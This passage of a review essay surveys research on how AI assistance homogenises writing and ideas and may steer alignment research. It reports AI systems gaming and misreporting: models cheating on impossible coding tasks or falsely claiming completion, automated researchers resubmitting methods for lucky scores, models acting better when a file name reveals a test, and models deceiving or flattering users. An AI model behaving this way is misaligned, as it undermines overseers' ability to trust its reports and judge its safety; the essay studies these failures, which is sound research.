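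Trends in published work can't show how long the effects last. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific papers, which found that papers became more alike in content and style after ChatGPT's release. That could mean the effect on each scientist is growing, or that more scientists are using AI.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* takes a theoretical approach. In its mathematical model, authors use the same AI system repeatedly and their style moves towards its style, but each also has a preferred style that pulls them back. The developer then retrains the system on what they wrote. Each round follows three rules:

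author's new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style

AI's new style = β × current style + (1 − β) × authors' average

Here α is how quickly authors adapt, λ is how strongly they conform to the AI, and β is how much of its old style the AI keeps after retraining. All three are between 0 and 1.

Suppose Eva likes 20 percent of her sentences to be long, Finn likes 60 percent, and the AI starts at 80 percent. Let α, λ and β all be 0.5. In the first round, Eva's target is 50, halfway between her preferred 20 and the AI's 80. She moves halfway there, from 20 to 35. Finn's target is 70, so he moves from 60 to 65. Their average is now 50, and retraining moves the AI halfway toward that average, from 80 to 65.

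| Round | Eva | Finn | Gap between them | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 35 | 65 | 30 | 65 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 63.8 | 25 | 58.1 |
| 3 | 38.9 | 61.4 | 22.5 | 54.1 |
| Long run | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

The difference between Eva and Finn shrinks by half and no further. If the developer never retrained the AI, they would end up at 50 and 70, which is also a gap of 20. When everyone conforms equally, retraining changes where writers end up without bringing them closer together. This partly answers Sourati and colleagues' worry that each round of training will pass on less variety.

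In this model, differences between authors persist if the authors keep some attachment to their own styles and those styles differ. If Eva and Finn had no such attachment (λ = 1), the gap between them would halve each round, from 40 to 20, 10 and then 5, and eventually vanish.

Personalised AI systems preserve more variety. If every author conforms equally, the final gap is:

final gap = original gap × (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

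Here ρ is the share of each system's retraining that uses only its own author's writing; the rest uses everyone's. With λ still at 0.5, the gap between Eva and Finn is 26.7 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, the gap returns to 40 because each system eventually learns its author's style.

Retraining did more harm in the paper's simulations of 100 authors who conformed to different degrees. There, a shared system that the developer kept retraining left less variety than one that never changed. Personalisation helped in these simulations too. The final diversity score tripled, from about 0.057 to 0.171, as personalisation (ρ) rose from 0 to 1.

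The model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that preferred styles never change. If Eva came to like long sentences after reading so many of them, the pull towards her old style would weaken. The model also assumes that retraining only averages what people write, but the AI in Glickman and Sharot's experiment exaggerated a bias in its training data. Finally, the model describes writing style, which may change more easily than ideas or opinions.

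But this outlook could be too pessimistic if people react against sounding like AI. According to 刘, more people now avoid words and sentence patterns that seem typical of AI. 刘 also cites Acerbi's point that globalisation has reduced some kinds of variety, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures keep appearing.

But wanting to stand out may not be enough to keep writers from conforming. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* also models writers who choose how much to conform by weighing the reward for writing like the AI against the penalty for giving up their own style and the value of being distinctive. When the reward is 1.5 and the other two are each 1, every writer moves a third of the way towards the AI's style, although the group would be best off if nobody moved. This is because a writer who conforms leaves the others with one fewer distinctive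 style to contrast with their own, and has no reason to count that loss.

### Remedies tested on model output

Users can sometimes get more varied answers by changing their prompts. Rewording the request helped in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, but in Wenger and Kenett's, telling chatbots to be bold did not make their answers less alike. Asking a model to write as a particular kind of person helps somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' test, these personas roughly doubled the share of unique supporting points, but it was still less than half the share among human writers.

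A good prompt helps only if people use it, and most people in Anderson and colleagues' experiment just pasted in the task. 刘 reports on a method from researchers at Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that doesn't depend on the user to supply a good prompt. The model first identifies the kind of task, then selects a prompt that encourages suitable variety. For an algebra problem, the prompt might call for several ways to reach the same correct answer.

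An article from Warwick Business School passes on advice for managers, such as asking for ideas from other industries, asking for several ways to frame a problem and increasing the randomness of the output. The suggestions are plausible, but the experiments behind the article tested a search tool, not these prompts. The advice about randomness is doubtful, since Wenger and Kenett got nonsense when they increased it. If every manager asks for ideas from other industries in the same words, their questions will also be alike again.

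Using several companies' models has had mixed results. It probably helps most when someone collects a long list of ideas from each model, as Terwiesch and colleagues did.

Developers can also change how they train models. Ordinary training on ratings reduces variety because it rewards each answer separately, as the bedroom example showed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, propose a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) that compares several answers to the same request. A program judges which answers mean the same thing, and each answer then gets this reward:

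reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug", and the other two are unlike any of the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so if its quality score is 0.9, its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. A distinctive joke with a quality score of 0.7 gets a higher reward, the full 0.7. A bad joke that scores 0.3 gets only 0.3 however unusual it is, so the model gains little by writing jokes that are unusual but bad.

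Li and colleagues tested this on two versions of Meta's Llama. The table gives the average number of different answers when a model gets the same request repeatedly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 5.28 | 2.95 |
| After training for quality alone | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 4.26 |

Training with DARLING did not lower quality. On one test judged by GPT-4o, the larger model's win rate was 80.4 percent after DARLING and 73.3 percent after training for quality alone.

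Before this training, the larger model recommended Amazon all four times when asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet. Afterwards it recommended Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. This addresses separate users getting the same first suggestion, without the users having to do anything. However, the experiment had no human users. People might still pick the most familiar suggestion, or edit different suggestions until they look alike. DARLING also compares a model's answers only with each other, so the reward doesn't discourage two companies' models from offering the same range of answers.

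### Remedies tested on people

The modified Google Search in the Warwick article, which doubled the number of distinct clusters of ideas, has stronger evidence that it works in practice. The researchers tested it with 104 people in a laboratory, and with 245 people from more than 40 countries in an online contest to reduce household food waste.

*Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age* (Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025) also reports that experts' solutions were 11 percent more creative with this tool. With ordinary search, experts did no better than novices. A company that gives its specialists a standard search tool may therefore be wasting some of their expertise.

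A chatbot designed for exploration is less certain to work as well. A search engine, like the cards in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, leaves people to work out the idea themselves, while a chatbot usually supplies it. An exploratory chatbot might get closer to the search tool's results if it offered unusual facts or examples and left the solution to the user.

People can also limit AI to certain stages of the work. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people considered the possible benefits and harms of an AI product, either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Teams listed effects, grouped them, and then proposed ways to prevent the harms. Only some teams had AI help.

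AI help improved the quality of the teams' work on the chatbot but made little difference to their work on the kidney system. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be less useful where a task needs deep expertise. Teams used the AI less while listing effects than in the later stages, and they preferred to decide for themselves when to consult it. The researchers recommend that AI give only hints at the start, and only when a team is stuck or running out of ideas. Later, it can help organise and refine the team's work.

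The workshops are better evidence that AI can help such teams than that this timing is best. They compared teams with and without AI, and much of the evidence for the timing is what participants did and liked. The 54 participants also made up only a small number of teams. Salas and Hosanagar's caption experiment gives the timing some independent support, since captions stayed varied when people used AI only to choose among captions they had written themselves.

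The advice to give hints instead of solutions fits less well with Kumar and colleagues' results, where strategies and hints harmed later unaided work more than ideas and answers did. Both findings can be right, because Govers and colleagues judged what teams produced with the AI available, while Kumar and colleagues tested individuals after taking it away. Kumar and colleagues also gave hints automatically, within seconds of people seeing each problem, whereas Govers and colleagues recommend waiting until a team is stuck. Hints might therefore help a team that only wants a good list of harms today, even if they would be a poor way to train its members.

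### Whether more varied ideas can still share a slant

Making ideas more varied doesn't necessarily remove a slant they share. Eva and Finn ended up 20 points apart whether or not the developer retrained the AI, so a measure of variety would be the same in both cases. But their average share of long sentences, initially 40 percent, stayed at 40 in the long run with retraining and rose to 60 without it.

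DARLING's diversity score also doesn't measure whether answers take different sides. Suppose a model gives eight different reasons to close the high street to cars and none to keep it open. All eight get full credit for diversity because each differs from the others. If the quality score slightly favours closing the street, training will keep rewarding that side. A developer could also reward a balance of positions, but would first have to know which questions need one.

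Using several models doesn't solve this either if they lean the same way, as the models in *IssueBench* did on many political issues. Balanced answers can also lack variety. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models could represent both sides evenly and still miss many of the arguments that people made.

Limiting AI to the later stages could just move its influence to those stages. If a team writes its own list of a product's harms and then has AI group them, the AI still influences which harms look important enough to deal with. The team could check for this by also grouping the harms without AI and comparing the results.

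Correcting a slant usually means changing what the tool shows. Warnings failed in the co-writing experiments, but broader search results did change people's opinions. Correcting a slant also requires knowing which way the tool leans, and counting distinct ideas won't reveal that.

The studies of these remedies focused on variety and quality, and don't show whether users' opinions shifted less. Researchers could test this by repeating the co-writing experiment with two assistants that favour the same side, one that repeats a single argument and one that makes many. More variety might even shift opinions more, because a writer who rejects one argument would soon get a different one for the same conclusion.

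## Whether AI help redirects alignment research

*Alignment research* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers now use AI to propose experiments, run them and interpret the results. The library in the earlier example would soon find out whether its evening events attracted visitors, but alignment researchers may not learn of their mistakes so quickly. If AI tools draw them towards the same few problems, or make weak evidence of safety look strong, they may discover the mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system.

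No experiment seems to have measured whether AI tools steer alignment researchers. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from studies of science as a whole, tests of AI systems on alignment tasks, and arguments about which mistakes people would miss.

### More papers, and perhaps fewer topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, measured with embeddings, than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which may mean that many people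 were working on one popular topic without building on each other's results.

The narrowing seems to have happened mainly because AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists mostly use them on questions for which plenty already exists. This differs from a chatbot suggesting the same idea to everyone. Most of the AI papers date from before chatbots and used AI for jobs such as sorting images. Only 0.75 percent of all the papers used AI, so a slightly narrower range among them may not have narrowed science as a whole. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

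James Evans, one of the researchers, says in a radio report by WYSO (2026) that scientists increasingly rely on AI to suggest research as well as to analyse existing data. This makes studies of scientists who use language models more relevant, but their findings on narrowing conflict. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), scientists who started drafting papers with a language model produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. They also cited a wider range of earlier work, including books and little-cited papers. But the analysis mentioned earlier, of more than 400,000 papers, found that papers became more alike after ChatGPT's release.

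Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, give a reason to be careful with such trends. They measured how much vocabulary random pairs of papers shared, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics hardly changed. In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike, and faster after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions, which more journals had begun to include. Removing 105 common phrases of this kind eliminated most of the extra similarity.

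Computer science, which includes most alignment research, was the exception. Its topics became steadily less varied throughout the decade, starting long before ChatGPT. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this narrowing to researchers crowding into popular areas such as deep learning. So a field can narrow considerably without chatbots, and a narrowing of alignment research would be weak evidence that AI tools caused it. However, two random papers from the same discipline have little in common anyway, so this method could easily miss a change within a small specialty.

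### Why reviewers might miss the mistakes

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make the most detailed case for worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI system deliberately sabotages it.

In one imagined scenario, a company gives AI more and more of the research on whether its next AI system is safe. Eventually someone has to combine all the evidence to estimate how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous system.

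The argument begins with *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is easy to supervise, even though nobody can write down exact rules for it, because people can see whether the answer is right. It is much harder to judge what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour after release. Researchers can't safely test the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to decide how far to trust substitute tests.

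Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task. It involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, the decisions that an AI brainstorming tool would affect most directly.

Human scientists have made bad judgements of this kind too. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They dropped the idea because later experiments contradicted it, but alignment researchers might not get the same chance to correct a mistake.

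Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI to be harder to spot than mistakes by people, mainly because developers train models on human approval. If an AI's draft reports each contained ten errors, reviewers might notice eight and miss two. Training that penalises the errors reviewers notice might remove all eight. The reports would then be much better, but finding no errors in a report wouldn't show that it had none. If training also made the reports more convincing, reviewers might start to miss errors they would once have caught.

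AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model being tested, and the model could then behave better than usual. Because AI can produce far more research than people can, reviewers may also have less time for each report.

Some evidence supports the argument's starting point. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases. The developers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Their claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is a prediction, and it would be hard to test because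 nobody can count undetected errors.

### Ten studies with the same weakness

Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

As an invented example, suppose that a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe system passes every study. All the studies rely on one assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Each study misses an unsafe system half the time if the assumption is right, and every time if it is wrong. A single study therefore misses an unsafe system 55 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1).

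Once the system has passed n studies, the chance that it is unsafe is:

chance it is unsafe = m / (1 + m)

Here m is the chance that an unsafe system would pass all n studies. It equals 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ, because there is a 10 percent chance that all the studies fail together. Someone who treats the studies as independent will wrongly calculate m as 0.55ⁿ.

| Studies passed | Chance it is unsafe, if treated as independent | Correct chance |
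|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

After ten studies, the company thinks the chance of danger is about 1 in 400, when it is really about 1 in 11. The only mistake is in how the company combined the studies. Nobody misreported anything, and each study's error rate of 55 percent is correct.

Ten more studies of the same kind barely reduce the risk. But suppose the company adds one study that doesn't rely on the shared assumption and also misses an unsafe system half the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 9.2 to 4.8 percent. A loss of variety in research methods could therefore do harm even if every paper improved.

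People share mistaken assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI would make this problem worse, because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Their argument fits the evidence that chatbots give different users similar ideas, but nobody has measured whether alignment studies done with AI share more hidden assumptions than studies done without it.

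### AI researchers with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the strongest evidence that AI can do some alignment research well. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, and received a score. The copies shared their results and tried again.

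The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers could not practise on, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the AI took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

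The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the AI tried roughly 150 methods and learned from the results. Because the scores vary slightly by chance, the best of 150 will also tend to overstate how good its method is. Still, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour, so it is cheap to let the AI keep trying.

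Human guidance made little difference. The AI did about as well in 30 further runs that started from one of the human ideas as in 30 runs where it chose its own direction. Giving the five copies different human ideas to start from didn't help either. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every run began with a survey of the existing literature.

The AI researchers did converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95 percent used a technique that trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Chen and colleagues think the dominant literature on each failure led to this convergence. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this sort of sameness.

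The sameness seems to have done little harm in these experiments. The variety of methods stayed about the same or fell slightly during a run, while the scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues found no link between variety and success. This evidence is limited because variety hardly changed, so the experiments can't show what a large change would do.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the AI more original by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. On the benchmarks used for scoring, the novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The same judge rated even the AI's usual methods as slightly more novel than the human ideas.

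The scores probably explain why convergence was harmless. On two of the failures, the AI researchers started with one kind of training and switched when another kind scored higher. Without scores, they would not have had that reason to switch. People had also made the hardest judgements beforehand, by deciding which failures to study and which tests to trust.

Even with clear scores, Chen and colleagues detected the AI cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, it resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance.

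Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, and that benchmarks only approximate how a model will behave in use. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. Their findings are therefore compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' argument. A company could accept both, using AI to fix the failures it can measure and keeping other people and methods on the rest. The danger would be treating success on measurable failures as evidence about failures nobody has built a test for.

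### How well models and experts judge proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested a task with no such score, judging whether a piece of research is worth doing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, and each proposal got four ratings. The researchers then discussed their ratings in pairs and could change them.

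Before they discussed the proposals, when one expert preferred one proposal to another, a second expert shared that preference only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the discussions, counting only ratings that the first expert felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

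| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work elsewhere | 23% |
| Different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter | 21% |
| One expert misread the proposal | 17% |
| One expert didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how closely a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
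| Other causes | 19% |

Over a third of the disagreements came from misreading, missing knowledge or unclear text and instructions, which a conversation can often fix. Another 44 percent came from differences in what the experts expected or valued, and careful people could keep disagreeing about those. The experts may also have disagreed partly because one model wrote all the proposals, so many were probably similar in quality.

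For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident expert had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other experts' ratings matched these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 percent, and none of the other 18 models was clearly better than chance. The 77 percent applies only to pairs with a clear favourite, so experts would agree less often about ordinary proposals. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results, so the test measures only agreement with experts, who might be wrong.

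The low initial agreement makes steering hard to detect. If AI advice changed a researcher's opinion of which projects are promising, colleagues would probably see it as just another difference of opinion. Finding the shift would require a comparison group.

Some of the disagreement is also useful, because researchers who expect different techniques to work will try different ones. They could lose that variety if they all let one model choose among their proposals.

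Using several models might not fully prevent this. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose between possible next steps for 19 machine learning papers. Some models consistently preferred directions the papers' authors had not chosen, and different models seemed to share some of these preferences. This is an early result, based on only 80 comparisons.

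Baig and colleagues' study suggests one way models' choices might be slanted. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated moderately with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with the models' own (−0.22 to 0.12). The models could apparently recognise a kind of novelty that experts liked, but gave it little weight when they chose. A team that used such a model to shorten a list of ideas might therefore lose some novel ones its members would have kept.

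Losing AI's own unusual ideas may matter less. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research available in 2025, with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models proposed similar tasks and methods, but rarely the specific approaches that people went on to take. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Those ideas were probably weak rather than overlooked, though experts disagreed in Baig and colleagues' study, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such ratings.

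AI-written research proposals can already enter the field unrecognised. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two to a real selection round for a research fellowship at Anthropic, where they competed with proposals by professional researchers. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Baig and colleagues had picked them from a set of 40 and lightly edited them, so the better result depended partly on human judgement. Neither ranking suggests that AI proposals would have dominated the programme.

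### Which research to give to AI

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how far people can rely on AI depends on how they can check its work. Some research aims to improve a number, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Empirical alignment research* is more like biology or physics, where people test an interpretation by making predictions and running more experiments, without a single score to measure success. *Conceptual alignment research* includes identifying new dangers, developing overall strategies and proposing approaches that nobody can test yet. People can check this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and in fields that depend on argument, such as philosophy, disagreements often last a very long time.

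Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing empirical research to AI, because people have a good record of evaluating experimental science and companies will want to solve the same problems to automate profitable fields such as medicine. He suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to test methods for checking conceptual research. For instance, AI could run many experiments on whether a debate between two AI systems helps people reach the right answer.

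This plan depends on separating the two kinds of research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the line is clear, because even routine experiments involve judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results. In Baig and colleagues' study, experts disagreed about the proposals even though all of them were for empirical projects, which is another reason for caution. However, the experts judged the proposals before anyone had run the experiments, and Carlsmith is optimistic about research whose results people can test. He also accepts that combining evidence into an overall judgement of safety is partly conceptual, so his plan still faces the problem of the ten correlated studies.

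Abram Demski, in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), prefers AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them. Demski works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment and found the models of the time useful for programming but almost useless for that research. The models tended to agree with whatever Demski said and repeat it back. Demski worried that AI would therefore speed up the development of more powerful systems more than it sped up safety research.

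The essay proposes pairing alignment researchers with engineers who build tools for them. A good assistant would ask what the researcher has in mind before giving advice, and experts could correct specific passages and see how each correction would change later answers. Demski thinks the researchers should have their own approach to alignment, because if their whole plan is to have AI speed up alignment research, they have no independent idea of what it should speed up.

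Demski also describes what looks like an accidental slant. In conversations about alignment, Claude kept suggesting Constitutional AI, a method its developer, Anthropic, had used to train it, as the solution to whatever problem they were discussing. In another conversation, it argued for studying neural networks "weight by weight" instead of taking a more theoretical approach. Demski believes Anthropic had only meant to teach the model some facts about itself. These are one person's impressions, mostly of models from before 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Demski noticed the slant, as an expert probably would, but beginners might not, and Demski suspects they benefit most from AI help.

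Working closely with an AI assistant keeps the researcher in charge, but the AI could influence them more than it would through a finished report, since co-writing with a biased assistant changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments did. But working through a problem step by step also gives the researcher more chances to catch a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help compare these arrangements. Teams of non-experts would use AI to tackle research problems that others had solved too recently for the answers to be in the model's training data, and the organisers would vary how the people and the AI worked together. Because the organisers would know the right answers, they could compare these teams with a group working without AI to see whether the AI led teams towards those answers or away from them.

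## How talking with AI may shape researchers' judgement of AI

Alignment researchers often study an AI system by talking to it. The conversation gives them evidence about the system, but it may also affect how they judge that evidence. Similarly, interviewing a charming job candidate gives an employer useful information but also makes them want to believe the best. The employer can check their impression with the candidate's last manager, but researchers have no comparable source on how an AI system will behave once it is far more capable than any before it.

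### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a model's answers when they know it is usually right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers point out that professional evaluators may assume a model is highly competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it, and may then assume it is well aligned too.

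In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose an answer and gave a probability that it was right, then asked GPT-3.5 about the question and could revise their answer. The researchers had already recorded GPT-3.5's answers, which were right on three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants also read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer.

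The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's guess in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability. A probability of 50 percent has log odds of 0, so someone who starts there ends up at:

new probability = e^shift / (1 + e^shift)

| | Average shift in log odds | From 50 percent to |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw no arguments | 1.60 | 83% |
| People who saw arguments for both answers | 1.07 | 74% |
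| Everyone, when the model's guess was right | 1.51 | 82% |
| Everyone, when the model's guess was wrong | 0.80 | 69% |

Someone who knew only that the model was right three times in four should raise their confidence in its answer from 50 to 75 percent. By that standard, people who saw both arguments moved about the right distance on average, and the others moved too far. But participants didn't know the exact figure, only that the model was right most of the time. And the probabilities given by people who saw both arguments matched the correct answers slightly less well than the others' did, perhaps because they moved on the wrong questions.

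People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model. The researchers had predicted that people with the model would do better than the model alone, but the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Seeing both arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

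People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's guess was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. So some people could catch the model's mistakes. But the overall accuracy implies that people also got about 100 questions wrong when the model's guess was right, so they would have done better by always accepting its guess.

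In the second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. Their confidence in the answers rose, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They think this happened partly because people knew some answers that the model didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

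Alignment researchers know far more about AI than these participants knew about Lojban, and the models in the study date from 2023. But the participants' questions had known answers, whereas a researcher who wrongly decides that a model is trustworthy may never learn of the mistake.

### Why David Dalrymple changed his mind

In 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether talking with AI had shaped the judgement of one of their own, David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad. Until recently, he directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK research agency ARIA. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* quotes him describing himself as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", meaning that he wanted mathematical proof that AI systems would behave as specified. He now thinks alignment is much easier than he used to.

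In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, Alfour and Dalrymple (davidad) debate Dalrymple's view that goodness is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently. He compares it to integrals, which he would expect aliens to calculate with much the same tricks as people. He argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped this concept "rather than merely mirroring human values". He thinks this happened because the most efficient way for a model to become good at strategy turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent.

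Dalrymple believed until 2012 that an AI system better than people at everything would also be morally better. He lost confidence in this after 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. The win showed Dalrymple that strategic skill could develop without wisdom. His confidence returned, he says, "as a result of talking to LLMs about it".

Center for Humane Technology's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself — And to Us?* (2026) describes a user who has spent over 1,000 hours with language models and who questions them about why they behave as they do, then analyses their answers. He believes people with this much experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

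*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, by Vals and davidad (David Dalrymple), lists three sources for Dalrymple's view of LLM alignment. The first is research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. Dalrymple takes this as a sign that models also generalise good behaviour. The second is a fall in models' scores on tests of misalignment, which he dates from mid-2024, though he thinks existing benchmarks measure goodness badly. Other researchers can check both of these. The third is his own direct investigation, which he calls "non-transferable", so anyone who wants to use it as evidence has to decide how far to trust his judgement.

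He thinks the benefits of letting AI systems continue to improve themselves now outweigh the risks, partly because freely available models are already close to being dangerous and better models could help defend against them. The interviewer, under the pseudonym Vals, asked whether impressions like his should count for more than the safer option of a pause.

### What long conversations do to the person

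Gabriel Alfour thinks people "fine-tune" their brains on whatever they spend time with. They form new associations, develop tastes and start to imagine how their usual companions would react. Someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden, for example, would begin to prefer some to others. In Alfour's view, neither intelligence nor personality protects anyone from this, so people who spend most of their time with an unreliable source gradually adapt to it.

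Alfour adds that people who can't get useful answers from chatbots tend to stop using them. If so, people with 1,000 hours of experience are more likely than others to think in ways that suit the models. A survey of experienced users might then find a favourable consensus even if talking with chatbots had changed nobody's mind.

Dalrymple accepts much of this. He says he deliberately let the conversations change him more so that he could learn more from them, and that he "would have stayed away from LLMs" if his only aim had been to protect his judgement. He thought the understanding he gained was worth the risk.

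The two also disagree about Claude Opus. Alfour, who has trained many language models, finds it very deceptive, both in conversation and when writing code. Dalrymple agrees that models often try to deceive their users, but blames training that rewards cheating on coding tasks, along with hostile instructions from the companies that build products on them. He distinguishes between a model that has learned what goodness is and one that reliably acts on it. That distinction is reasonable, but it lets his theory explain both good and bad behaviour, which makes it harder to disprove.

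Dalrymple's earlier beliefs could support either interpretation. The models can't have given him the idea that intelligence brings morality, because he held it long before they existed. But people in the co-writing experiments were worst at noticing a slant that matched their own opinion, and he was returning to a view he had once held, so he may have been less likely to notice any slant towards it.

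### Vendrov's dilemma

Ivan Vendrov started the wider debate with a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that Dalrymple changed his mind mostly by talking to language models for thousands of hours. Vendrov argued that if Dalrymple is wrong, the models have misled someone who understands the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, and if he is right, technical alignment is "basically solved" and "Alignment researchers can go home." Vendrov later conceded that the post did not fairly represent Dalrymple's position and added a passage in Dalrymple's own words.

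Several commenters thought the choice was too stark. One suggested that conversations with a model are some evidence that it is well aligned, and that Dalrymple is overconfident for ordinary reasons. Another understood him to mean only that AI development has a better starting point than people had expected. He puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 percent and calls it unacceptable, which supports that reading.

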